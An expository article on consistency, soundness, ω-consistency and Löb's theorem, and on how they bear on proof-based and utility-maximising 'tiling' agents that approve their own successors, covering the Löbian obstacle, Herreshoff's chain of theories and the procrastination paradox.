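# Soundness and ω-consistency assumptions in tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle

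## What do consistency, soundness and ω-consistency require, and why can no theory vouch for itself?

A tiling agent is a formal model of an artificial intelligence that builds a successor of nearly the same design, or rewrites itself into one, only when it can prove that doing so serves its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described such agents in 2013, along with a difficulty called the Löbian obstacle. The agent has to rely on theorems that its successor has not proved yet, but Löb's theorem, a result of mathematical logic from the 1950s, implies that a consistent theory cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The known ways around the obstacle differ mostly in whether they preserve only the consistency of the agent's theory, part of its soundness, or all of its soundness. These terms have exact meanings in logic, and treating them as synonyms leads to misreading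 most results in the area.

### Numbers, proofs and sentences

A *theory*, in the logician's sense, is a list of axioms together with everything that follows from them. The list may be infinite, but a computer program must be able to recognise the axioms. The base theory here is Peano arithmetic (PA). It has a handful of axioms for zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication, and the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n has it, then every number has it. PA contains one induction axiom for each property its language can express.

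PA is meant to describe the standard numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and "true" always means true of these numbers. But no list of axioms describes only these numbers. Suppose we add to PA a new name c and the axioms "c is not 0", "c is not 1", "c is not 2" and so on. A proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many of these axioms, and those hold if c names a large enough standard number. So no proof reaches a contradiction, and a theory without contradictions has a model, a structure in which all its axioms hold. In this model, c is an extra element that comes after every standard number. Such nonstandard models matter because a theory can prove "there is a number with property P" even though no standard number has the property.

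Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness paper made theories a subject of arithmetic. A formula is a string of symbols and a proof is a sequence of formulas, so a fixed coding scheme can assign each a number. A mechanical procedure can then check whether the number x encodes a proof in T of the formula with code y. PA proves the correct answer in every case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains. The arithmetical sentence "T proves φ" abbreviates "there is a number that encodes a proof of φ in T", and "T is consistent" abbreviates "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in T".

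Logicians sort arithmetical sentences by the quantifiers ("for all", "there is") that precede a mechanically checkable part. In the examples below, we use moments of time in place of numbers and assume that a program can compute what happens at any given moment.

| Class | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Π1 | for all x | The world is never destroyed. |
| Σ1 | there is an x | The button is pressed at some time. |
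| Π2 | for all x there is a y | Every request is answered later. |
| Σ2 | there is an x such that for all y | From some day on, the alarm stays silent. |

The subscript is the number of quantifier blocks, and the letter shows which kind of quantifier comes first. Negating a Σn sentence gives a Πn sentence, and vice versa. Every sentence also belongs to all the higher classes, since one can always add a quantifier that doesn't change its meaning.

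PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. If someone presses the button at moment 17, a calculation about moment 17 proves that someone presses it. A false Π1 sentence has a finite refutation, but a true one may have no such proof, because no finite number of safe days establishes that the world lasts forever.

### From consistency to soundness

A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction, and *sound* if every sentence of arithmetic that it proves is true. Partial forms of soundness lie between the two. In *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) call a theory Γ-sound, for a class Γ of sentences, if all its theorems in Γ are true. From here on, every theory contains PA.

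Consistency implies Π1-soundness. Suppose T proves a false Π1 sentence, "every number has P", where P is mechanically checkable. Then some standard number k lacks P. PA can prove this by carrying out the check, so T proves it too. But T also proves that k has P, because it proves that every number does, so T is inconsistent. Therefore, if a consistent theory proves that the world is never destroyed, it never is. But a consistent theory may prove "the button is pressed at some time" even if nobody ever presses it, because no finite calculation refutes that sentence.

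To exclude false theorems of higher classes one needs more. A theory is *n-consistent* if it is consistent with every true Πn sentence. Łełyk and Walsh record that n-consistency, Σn-soundness and Πn+1-soundness are the same condition, and the argument goes round in a circle:

1. Suppose T proves a false Πn+1 sentence, "for all x, σ(x)", where σ is Σn. Then σ(k) is false for some standard k, and its negation is a true Πn sentence. T proves σ(k), so T contradicts that truth. Hence n-consistency implies Πn+1-soundness.
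2. Every Σn sentence is also a Πn+1 sentence, by an idle quantifier. Hence Πn+1-soundness implies Σn-soundness.
3. If T contradicts a true Πn sentence, T proves the negation, which is a false Σn sentence. Hence Σn-soundness implies n-consistency.

For n = 0, this means that consistency and Π1-soundness coincide. Elementary arithmetic, which is much weaker than PA, already proves the equivalence, so the three forms are interchangeable in PA proofs.

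ω-consistency is a condition of another kind. A theory is *ω-inconsistent* if there is a property that it proves of 0, of 1, of 2 and so on through all the standard numbers, while it also proves that some number lacks the property. Otherwise it is ω-consistent. An ω-inconsistent theory need not contain a contradiction, because any one proof draws on only finitely many of the separate cases, and in a nonstandard model the exception can be one of the extra elements. Gödel used ω-consistency in 1931 to replace the assumption of soundness in his first incompleteness theorem by what he called a "purely formal and much weaker one".

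An ω-consistent theory is Σ2-sound. Suppose T proves a false Σ2 sentence, "there is an x such that for all y, R(x, y)", with R checkable. Since the sentence is false, for each standard number n there is some y for which R(n, y) fails. PA can verify that failure, so PA proves that n is not a witness, and so does T. But T also proves that there is a witness, which makes it ω-inconsistent. By the equivalence above, an ω-consistent theory is also Π3-sound. The argument fails at Σ3, because ruling out a witness there would require PA to prove a true Σ2 sentence, and PA does not prove all of those.

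In the following table each condition implies all the conditions above it.

| Condition | Equivalent to | Lowest class in which a false theorem can occur |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Π1-soundness | Σ1 |
| 1-consistency | Σ1-soundness, Π2-soundness | Σ2 |
| 2-consistency | Σ2-soundness, Π3-soundness | Σ3 |
| ω-consistency | no single level of n-consistency | Σ3 |
| Soundness | n-consistency for every n | none |

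The levels from 3-consistency upwards are missing because they cannot be ranked in a single line with ω-consistency. Salehi (2022), in *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption*, proves that ω-consistency does not imply Σ3-soundness and that Σm-soundness does not imply ω-consistency for any m, however large. The proof of the second result starts with a true sentence "for all x, σ(x)", with σ in Σm, that does not follow from PA even with the help of all true Πm sentences. Adding the axioms σ(0), σ(1), σ(2) and so on to PA, together with "some number does not satisfy σ", gives an ω-inconsistent theory. This theory is still consistent with every true Πm sentence, and is therefore Σm-sound.

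### Two theories with false theorems

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, proved below from Löb's theorem, states that no consistent theory containing PA proves its own consistency. It yields the standard example of a consistent but unsound theory: PA with the additional axiom "PA is inconsistent".

If this theory proved a contradiction, PA alone could refute the added axiom and so prove "PA is consistent". By the second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot do this if it is consistent, so the extended theory is consistent too. But its new axiom, "there is a number that encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA", is a false Σ1 sentence. The theory is also ω-inconsistent. For each standard number, PA proves that it does not encode such a proof, yet the extended theory proves that some number does. In a model of the theory, that number is a nonstandard element, larger than every standard number.

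The theory even proves its own inconsistency, since any proof in PA is also a proof in the extension. It is nevertheless consistent, so all its Π1 theorems are true. If it proves that a danger never arises, that is true, but it could prove that a program eventually halts when the program never does.

ω-consistency excludes this example but not every theory with a false theorem. Lajevardi and Salehi (2023), in *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences*, cite a result that goes back to the logician Georg Kreisel: there is a false sentence K such that PA + K is ω-consistent. The construction needs the diagonal lemma, a general device of Gödel's type for self-reference. For any formula A(x), the lemma produces a sentence D such that PA proves "D if and only if A holds of the code of D".

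Salehi uses the lemma to construct a sentence K that PA proves equivalent to "PA + K is ω-inconsistent". K is Σ3, and Salehi first shows that an ω-consistent theory stays ω-consistent when a true Σ3 sentence is added. If K were true, PA + K would be ω-consistent by that result but ω-inconsistent by what K expresses. So K is false, which means that PA + K is ω-consistent even though it proves a false sentence, K itself. PA also proves that K is equivalent to "PA is ω-inconsistent", so this example repeats the previous one a few levels higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

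Salehi uses K to show a further weakness of ω-consistency. If theories grow step by step and each stage is consistent, so is their union, because a contradiction would use finitely many axioms and would therefore appear at some stage. The same does not hold for ω-consistency. One can start from PA + K and keep adding either a sentence or its negation, choosing each time so that the theory remains ω-consistent (one of the two choices always works). The union decides every sentence of arithmetic. The only ω-consistent theory that does so is the set of all arithmetical truths, which does not include K, so the union is ω-inconsistent although every stage was ω-consistent. Salehi quotes the logician Smoryński, who found the concept "pointless", and is inclined to abandon it. This view has some merit for an agent that cares about the truth of particular theorems, because 2-consistency secures the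 same classes of theorems and fits into the general scheme.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose we want a sound theory T to prove its own soundness. No single sentence of arithmetic expresses full soundness, because arithmetic cannot define its own truth. (It can define truth for a restricted class of sentences such as Σ3, so a single sentence can express Σ3-soundness.) The usual substitute is the *soundness schema* for T, which contains the sentence "if T proves φ, then φ" for each φ. If T proved the instance for 0 = 1, it would also prove its own consistency, because T refutes 0 = 1.

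Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, states that if T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A. T can therefore prove instances of this schema only for sentences it already proves, so these instances add nothing.

Write □X for the arithmetical sentence "T proves X". The proof uses three facts about □, besides the diagonal lemma:

- **(a)** If T proves X, then T proves □X. The proof of X has a code, and PA can check it.
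- **(b)** T proves that □(X → Y) and □X together imply □Y. One joins the two proofs and adds a line.
- **(c)** T proves that □X implies □□X. This is fact (a) again, now as a theorem inside T. According to the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency*, the verification takes about a dozen pages of tedious work.

Assume that T proves □A → A. Then:

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence S such that T proves S ↔ (□S → A).
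2. In particular T proves S → (□S → A), and by (a) it proves □(S → (□S → A)).
3. Two uses of (b) turn this into □S → (□□S → □A).
4. By (c), T proves □S → □□S. With step 3, T proves □S → □A.
5. The assumption was □A → A. So T proves □S → A.
6. But □S → A is the right-hand side of the equivalence in step 1. So T proves S.
7. By (a), T proves □S.
8. From steps 5 and 7, T proves A.

If we replace "is provable" with "is true", the same reasoning becomes Curry's paradox, which the chapter uses to prove that Santa Claus exists. Löb's version is not paradoxical, because step 5 needs the assumption □A → A, which a consistent theory does not prove for most sentences A.

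Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is 0 = 1. Suppose T proves its own consistency, "not □(0 = 1)". Then T proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, since an implication with a false antecedent holds. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. Löb's theorem also follows from the second theorem, which makes it less mysterious. If T proves □A → A, then T + "not A" proves that T does not prove A, which amounts to proving that T + "not A" is consistent. Since T + "not A" proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent by the second theorem, so T proves A.

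### Being sound and proving it

None of this casts doubt on the soundness of PA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, all theorems of PA are true of the natural numbers, yet PA proves the formal version of this fact, "if PA proves B, then B", only when it proves B. Soundness depends on whether a theory's theorems are true of the numbers, not on whether the theory proves a sentence expressing its soundness.

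PA is consistent but does not prove its own consistency. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency, so a theory's proof of its own consistency would be no evidence that it is consistent. The theory PA + "PA is inconsistent" is consistent but proves its own inconsistency.

If PA proves "PA proves A", then PA does prove A, because PA is Σ1-sound and so any proof that PA proves to exist does exist. Anyone who accepts PA's soundness can use this rule when reasoning about PA from outside, but the rule does not make "if PA proves A, then A" a theorem of PA. Similarly, PA proves for each standard n that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, but it does not prove the general statement that no number encodes one.

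Adding the soundness schema for PA to PA gives a stronger theory, which is sound if PA is. By Löb's theorem, the new theory does not prove its own soundness schema, and adding that schema produces another theory with the same limitation. Set theory also proves that PA is sound, but relying on that proof means assuming that set theory is sound, at least for arithmetic. At some point trust in a theory has to come from outside it, which is awkward for an agent whose successor is to reason in the same theory. Löb's theorem does allow infinite chains in which each theory proves the next one sound, but Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that the theories in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain of this kind are consistent but unsound.

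## Why does an agent that builds a successor need more than its successor's consistency?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has a goal G, a theory T and a list of possible actions. It performs an action b only after proving in T that b leads to G, meaning that if the agent performs b, then G holds. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky explains that "tiling" refers to the repeating pattern that such agents create.

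Building a successor is one of the possible actions. Suppose the successor has the same goal and the same rule but uses a theory S. The parent needs a proof in T that building it leads to G, and the obvious proof has four steps:

1. The successor performs an action b only if it has found a proof in S that b leads to G. The parent knows this from reading the successor's design.
2. So if the successor performs b, then S proves that b leads to G.
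3. If S proves that b leads to G, then b leads to G.
4. So if the successor performs b, then G holds.

Step 3 is an instance of the soundness schema for S. It looks harmless because the designers would not have given the agent a theory whose proofs they distrusted.

The argument doesn't cover a successor that finds no proof. For this case, Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, add a fallback action, which can be as simple as doing nothing. A clever but unreliable component, the suggester, proposes an action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the fallback if the proof is invalid. Before it builds a successor of this kind, the parent has to prove that the successor's fallback is at least as good as its own, and that the successor never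 does worse than its fallback. To prove the second part, the parent uses the fact that the successor's program either takes the fallback or takes an action that S proves is at least as good. The schema for S then lets the parent conclude that such an action really is at least as good. The parent doesn't know which observation and action will come up, so it needs the schema in a general form: for every number n, if S proves φ(n), then φ(n).

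### How much soundness the goal requires

The parent needs S to be right only about sentences of the form "b leads to G", and their logical class depends on G. Suppose the goal is that the world is never destroyed, which is Π1, and that a calculation can settle whether the successor performs b. Then "b leads to G" means that at every moment x, either the successor has not performed b or the world still exists. This is also Π1. Since PA proves that consistency and Π1-soundness are equivalent, a parent that can prove "S is consistent" can also prove step 3.

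Now suppose the goal is for the button to be pressed at some time. Take S to be PA + "PA is inconsistent", and let b be the action of starting a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA and presses the button when it finds one. S proves that the search will succeed, so the successor starts the program, but nothing ever presses the button. A parent that reasons in PA + "PA is consistent" can prove both that S is consistent and that the search will fail.

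For checkable actions, the following conditions on S are enough:

| Goal | Class of "b leads to G" | What the parent must prove about S |
|---|---|---|
| The world is never destroyed. | Π1 | Consistency |
| The button is pressed at some time. | Σ1 | 1-consistency |
| Every request is answered later. | Π2 | 1-consistency |
| From some day on, the alarm stays silent. | Σ2 | 2-consistency |

If the action is not checkable, the parent may need a stronger assumption. For example, "The successor keeps the valve shut forever" is a Π1 sentence, so its negation is Σ1, and the parent then needs 1-consistency even when its goal is Π1. A design that has to work for every goal expressible in arithmetic needs the whole schema.

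### Why the parent cannot check the proofs in advance

If the parent could see the successor's proofs, it would often need no schema. If S has no axioms that T lacks, the parent could repeat in T any proof in S that b leads to G. But the successor will respond to observations that the parent has not made. The successor may also be better at finding proofs, which is a common reason for building it, and it may build successors of its own.

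Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopt what they call the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that a tiling result has to allow for a parent that cannot predict what its successor will do. The parent must rely on general properties of the successor, such as acting only on proofs in S.

### What happens when both theories are the same

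An agent that is satisfied with its theory would naturally give its successor the same one, so that S = T. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it is easy to write down a theory that proves its own soundness schema. The diagonal lemma gives one that extends ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, any such theory is inconsistent.

By Löb's theorem, for any action b, if T proves "if T proves that b leads to G, then b leads to G", then T proves that b leads to G. A parent that could prove this conditional for every action could therefore prove that every action leads to G, and its rule would permit all of them. In the version with a fallback, T would prove that no action is worse than the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy.

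A consistent theory, as ZFC is widely believed to be, does not prove its own schema. The argument therefore fails at step 3, and the parent cannot use it to approve even an exact copy of itself. This is the Löbian obstacle, and it remains when the goal is Π1, because the parent then needs T to prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Soares see one advantage in this failure, since an agent that fully trusted its own future reasoning could put off a task forever.

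They find the same obstacle in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Such a machine cannot prove the consistency of a successor that uses its own theory. It also cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than leaving its program unchanged, because it cannot prove that its present theory is consistent. If that theory were inconsistent, the machine might accept any proposal, including, by luck, the best possible one.

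### A ladder with finitely many rungs

The simplest remedy is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T0 be PA, and form each theory Tn+1 by adding to Tn the soundness schema for Tn. An agent that uses T7 can prove that the theorems of T6 are true, so it can approve a successor that uses T6. That successor can approve one that uses T5, and so on. The first agent's trust extends to all of these successors, because building the T5 agent is one more action that the T6 agent proves to lead to G. The seventh successor uses T0. It can still act on proofs, but this argument no longer allows it to approve a successor.

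If PA is sound, every theory on the ladder is sound too, so the agents can pursue goals of any logical form. Fallenstein and Soares, who start from ZFC instead of PA, still find the remedy unsatisfactory because it allows only a limited number of rewrites.

The number of rewrites stays finite even if the theories are indexed by infinite ordinals, which continue past the counting numbers with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Let Tω contain the axioms of all the theories Tn. An agent that uses Tω can prove each Tn sound, so its successor can use T1000 or T1000000. But the agent has to pick some finite n, and after that only n rewrites remain. Starting at ω + 1 or much higher only delays this choice, since every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Starting at an infinite ordinal does mean that the designers no longer have to fix the number of rewrites in advance.

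Each rewrite also gives a system that was supposed to improve itself a weaker mathematical theory. T7 proves that T6 is consistent, so a T7 agent can know that a search for contradictions in T6 will never succeed. Its successor, which uses T6, cannot prove this. The successor also cannot recover the loss by building an agent that uses T7. T7 contains T6, so if T6 proved T7 consistent, it would also prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. An endless line of successors needs a sequence of theories with no lowest one, and Fallenstein constructs sound theories of this kind by requiring each to prove only the Π1-soundness of the next.

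### Does this matter for agents that do not act on proofs?

Nobody in this debate expects a real AI to prove that its actions lead to good outcomes. People predict their own behaviour reasonably well without formal proofs, and engineers verify many programs even though no algorithm can verify all of them. So it is fair to doubt that a limit on proof-based agents matters much for a machine that learns and estimates.

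The example of software verification is weaker than it looks, because an engineer usually verifies a program by following what it does. For example, the engineer sees that a loop must end because a counter falls with every pass. A parent cannot follow the reasoning of a more capable successor in this way, so it needs the general argument that the successor reasons correctly, which Löb's theorem blocks. However, this reply assumes that the parent wants a proof.

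In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky wants something like a proof because separate risks accumulate over many self-modifications. Proofs add no new, independent risk at each step if their axioms are true, but consistent axioms would not be enough for this. In an interview, MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein says that a risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would suffice to preserve a goal through billions of rewrites with 99 per cent probability. Over one billion rewrites, the total risk would be about 1 per cent. Experiments cannot establish such a low risk for a system that will later act in situations that nobody can simulate today.

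The interviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised a suggestion by Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, to start with martingales, a statistical tool that can bound the probability of failure over very long periods. Fallenstein agreed that this would permit somewhat larger risks at some steps, but argued that most steps would still require extreme confidence and that formally verified proofs are the only known way to reach it. Fallenstein's argument makes a good case for proofs about a successor's program, but it does not show that an AI would make billions of rewrites, each capable of corrupting its goals.

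Some evidence suggests that the obstacle extends beyond proof search. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies the proof of Löb's theorem to "the agent believes X" in place of "T proves X". Standard logics of belief include the three facts that the proof needs, and they also assume that a rational agent does not believe a contradiction. If self-referential sentences are available, a contradiction follows from this assumption by Löb's theorem. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem. However, the standard logics describe highly idealised agents, which believe every logical consequence of their beliefs.

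MIRI made a broader claim in a reply to reviewers published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, writing that the systems it has in mind need not resemble theorem-provers any more than humans do. Theorems about PA cannot settle whether such systems face the Löbian obstacle. A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement also objected that so many unrelated models of AI are possible that work on any one of them will probably be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that people can at least say what a precise model cannot do. He compared such a model to a theoretical chess player with unlimited computing power. That player is very different from Deep Blue, but he argued that someone who cannot describe even that player has not understood the game.

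### Agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues drop the requirement of proof. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they study agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT). Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. It can also modify itself by fixing in advance how it will respond to other observations. It trusts its other decisions if it does not prefer to fix them.

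One version, UDT 1.1, selects a response to every possible observation in a single calculation. If a policy's utility depends only on the outward behaviour it produces, so the environment does not penalise agents for how they think, then every policy that involves self-modification has an equally good alternative without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues consider this result unsatisfying because no decision depends on trusting another.

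UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, which is closer to the situation of a parent and a successor, but separate choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent must press a green or a red button on two occasions, with its memory of the first erased before the second. It receives $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it chooses red now, so it would have a reason to modify itself. One can prove a tiling theorem by assuming that such problems never arise, but the agent's trust then comes directly from that assumption.

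The main theorem makes the agent reason about its own rule. It has five assumptions:

- Each self-modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation and cannot trigger further self-modifications.
- Forcing a response is worth as much as having a policy that already includes it.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, although it need not know which actions will result.
- The agent is certain that the response it would choose at the other observation is also the best one in combination with its best ordinary action now.
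- The agent expects the response selected by this joint maximisation to be worth at least as much as the best specific response it could force.

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. Forcing a response gains nothing, because the agent expects its own rule to do at least as well and knows it will follow that rule.

Demski and colleagues' fifth assumption, Faith in Joint Argmax, plays the role that the soundness schema played for the proof-based parent. It is a strong assumption because the agent has to know how good its choice will be before it knows what the choice is, like a chess player who knows the value of the next move without having found it. They concede that this almost violates the Vingean principle. They also note that the agent must form expectations about its own expectations, which brings back difficulties of self-reference. They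 present their results as mathematical sketches. The theorem concerns the agent's own estimates, so it does not guarantee that the agent's later decisions are good. It also does not rule out that an agent modifies itself out of indifference.

According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from a training programme for AI safety researchers, Demski has since made decision theory a lower priority. He now models human scientific progress and AI progress as two logical inductors and asks when one should trust the other. Logical inductors are procedures that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they compute.

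## What goes wrong when every theory proves the next one fully sound?

The finite ladder runs out because it has a lowest theory. Numbering the theories upward without end avoids this. The first agent uses T0, its successor uses T1, and so on. Each Tn consists of PA and the soundness schema for Tn+1, so an agent that uses Tn can approve a successor that uses Tn+1, whatever the goal is.

The axioms of each theory refer to the next theory, so there is no place to begin defining them one at a time. The diagonal lemma resolves this apparent circularity by defining all the theories at once, but every theory defined this way is inconsistent.

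### The naive chain

If we remove T0 and renumber the remaining theories so that T1 comes first, the shortened chain satisfies the same definition. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that such a definition has only one solution, in the sense that PA proves that any two sequences satisfying it have the same theorems at every position. So PA proves that T0 and T1 have the same theorems. Since T0 proves that T1 is consistent, it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. Stiennon also argues, more briefly, that a sequence of inconsistent theories satisfies the definition, so it must be the only solution.

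The inconsistency also follows directly from Löb's theorem, and this derivation makes clearer what a repair has to avoid. Let X be the sentence "every theory in the chain is inconsistent".

1. Suppose PA proves X. Then every Tn proves X, and in particular proves that Tn+1 is inconsistent.
2. Tn also proves that Tn+1 is consistent. So Tn is inconsistent, for every n.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA proves "if PA proves X, then X".
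4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. Since PA is sound, X is true.

Step 2 uses only the consistency of the next theory, so replacing the soundness schema with a consistency statement would not help. Łełyk and Walsh record the general result, which they credit to Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay. For any computable sequence of consistent theories, PA cannot prove the statement "for every n, Tn proves that Tn+1 is consistent", even if that statement is true.

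### Herreshoff's repair

Herreshoff found a way to arrange this, described in the 2013 paper with Yudkowsky. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is standard set theory without the axiom of choice. Tn now consists of PA and, for every formula φ, the axiom "if ψ(n), then for every x, if Tn+1 proves φ(x), then φ(x)".

If ZF is consistent, each ψ(n) is true, and PA can prove it by checking the single number n. Tn therefore proves the soundness schema for Tn+1 unconditionally, as in the naive chain. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, because this would amount to proving ZF consistent. The Löbian argument above therefore fails at step 3.

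It remains to show that the new theories are consistent. Fallenstein gives a version of the proof for a related chain, and it carries over:

1. Work in ZF and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that encodes a proof of a contradiction.
2. PA refutes ψ(n) by checking n. The extra axioms of Tn then have a false condition and add nothing, so Tn has the same theorems as PA.
3. For every k below n, PA proves ψ(k). So Tn−1 amounts to PA with the soundness schema for PA, Tn−2 is one rung higher, and T0 is the nth rung of the finite ladder.
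4. ZF proves that every theory on the finite ladder is sound, so T0 is consistent.
5. ZF has now proved "if ZF is inconsistent, T0 is consistent". This is equivalent to "if T0 is inconsistent, ZF is consistent".
6. Now leave ZF and suppose that T0 really is inconsistent. ZF can verify the contradiction, so by step 5 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF is inconsistent.

So T0 is consistent if ZF is. The later theories are then consistent too, because Tn proves every theorem of Tn+1. PA can verify any proof in Tn+1, and the schema then yields the proof's conclusion in Tn.

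The proof assumes in the metatheory that ZF is consistent, but not that it is sound. Fallenstein points out that ZF is not needed at all, since ψ(n) can be stated in terms of contradictions in T0 itself. The proof then assumes only that the theories on the finite ladder are consistent, which follows from the soundness of PA.

The first agent can approve a successor that uses T1 but not one that uses T0, which is why a successor would use T1 even though T0 contains all the later theories. The successors lose some theorems, but *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start, which here is PA.

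The logician Albert Visser had earlier constructed a very similar chain over PA. In the version that Łełyk and Walsh present, the condition determines which axioms a theory has. If no number up to n encodes a contradiction in ZF, the axioms of Tn are the soundness schema for Tn+1. Otherwise, Tn is just the base theory, a fragment of arithmetic weaker than PA. The consistency proof is almost the same. Neither Visser's theories nor Herreshoff's are 1-consistent.

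### Every agent expects a contradiction in ZF

Each theory Tn in Herreshoff's chain proves that ZF is inconsistent. The proof uses the sentence Y, "for every n, Tn proves that ZF is inconsistent".

1. Suppose PA proves Y. Choose any n, and reason in Tn with the added assumption that ZF is consistent.
2. The assumption implies ψ(n), so whatever Tn+1 proves is true. By Y, Tn+1 proves that ZF is inconsistent. So ZF is inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption.
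3. Hence Tn without the assumption proves that ZF is inconsistent. This holds for every n, so Y is true.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Y.

T0 therefore proves that ψ(n) fails for some n. But it also proves each of ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, so it is ω-inconsistent. It proves the Σ1 sentence "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF", which is false if ZF is consistent. The assumption that guarantees the chain's consistency therefore also guarantees that its theories are unsound.

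An agent that uses T0 would expect a search for a contradiction in ZF to succeed eventually. It would also wrongly conclude that some distant successor will be unable to approve another by this method, because T0 proves that there is a first n at which ψ(n) fails and that that Tn has only the theorems of PA. The agent could not say which successor this is, because for every particular n it can prove that the link from Tn to Tn+1 holds. In fact all the links hold, and every successor makes the same mistake about those that come after it.

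### The procrastination paradox

Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong proved that replacing ψ with another condition never avoids the problem. If each theory in a computable chain of consistent theories containing PA proves the full soundness schema for the next, then all their models are nonstandard, so no theory in the chain is true of the ordinary numbers.

The proof formalizes what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step, it can press the button or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a good argument that someone will press it later still. Either way the goal is achieved, so it concludes that waiting is fine. But the same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent waits forever.

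The formal version has one agent for each number n. Agent n uses Tn and presses the button unless Tn proves that a later agent will. The diagonal lemma gives a formula P(n), meaning "agent n presses the button", that PA proves equivalent to "Tn does not prove that some agent after n presses the button".

1. Reason in Tn about agent n + 1. If that agent presses the button, then some agent after n presses it.
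2. If agent n + 1 does not press, then Tn+1 proves that some agent after n + 1 does. By the soundness schema for Tn+1, some such agent really does.
3. So Tn proves that some agent after n presses the button, and agent n therefore waits.
4. This argument applies to every n, so nobody ever presses the button. But T0 proves that somebody does.

T0 is therefore unsound. It is also ω-inconsistent, because it proves that some agent presses the button, yet PA can prove that any given agent waits by checking the proof that led that agent to wait. The standard numbers cannot satisfy all these theorems together, so any model of T0 must contain a nonstandard agent that presses the button. The same argument applies to every later theory.

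The formula P refers to the whole chain, so arithmetic has to be able to define the sequence of theories. Yudkowsky's write-up of the theorem omitted this condition, which came up only in later discussion. The condition is harmless for tiling agents, because a machine can use the chain only if a program can generate the theories. The proof needs the soundness schema only for the sentence "some agent after n presses the button", which is Σ2. This agrees with a theorem by Pakhomov and Walsh, included in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), that no computable chain of Σ2-sound theories has each theory proving that the next is Σ2-sound.

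Fallenstein and Soares formalise the story with a single theory that proves its own soundness schema. Pressing the button has utility 1, waiting has the utility of whatever the agent does next, and the fallback action is to press. Their general argument for approving a successor then shows that waiting is at least as good as pressing. Such a theory is inconsistent, but the theorem about chains shows that consistent theories lead to the same bad decision. An agent that uses ZFC cannot justify waiting, so it takes the fallback and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how the paradox is solved in ZFC, and that any way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

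### Probabilities in place of proofs

The theorem concerns theories that prove sentences outright, so an agent that assigns probabilities might escape it. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed a logic that assigns probabilities to sentences in a language that can also refer to those probabilities. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the statement that it does has probability 1. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth.

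Because the bounds are strict, self-reference does not produce a contradiction. For example, a sentence G can be equivalent to "the probability of G is below 1/2". If its probability were below 1/2, the system would be certain of this and would have to give G probability 1. If it were above 1/2, the system would have to give G probability 0. So the probability is exactly 1/2, and the system remains uncertain whether it is slightly less. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that introduced the result to a wider audience, presents it as a new approach to building successors that trust as much mathematics as the original. But according to Fallenstein and Soares, the system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

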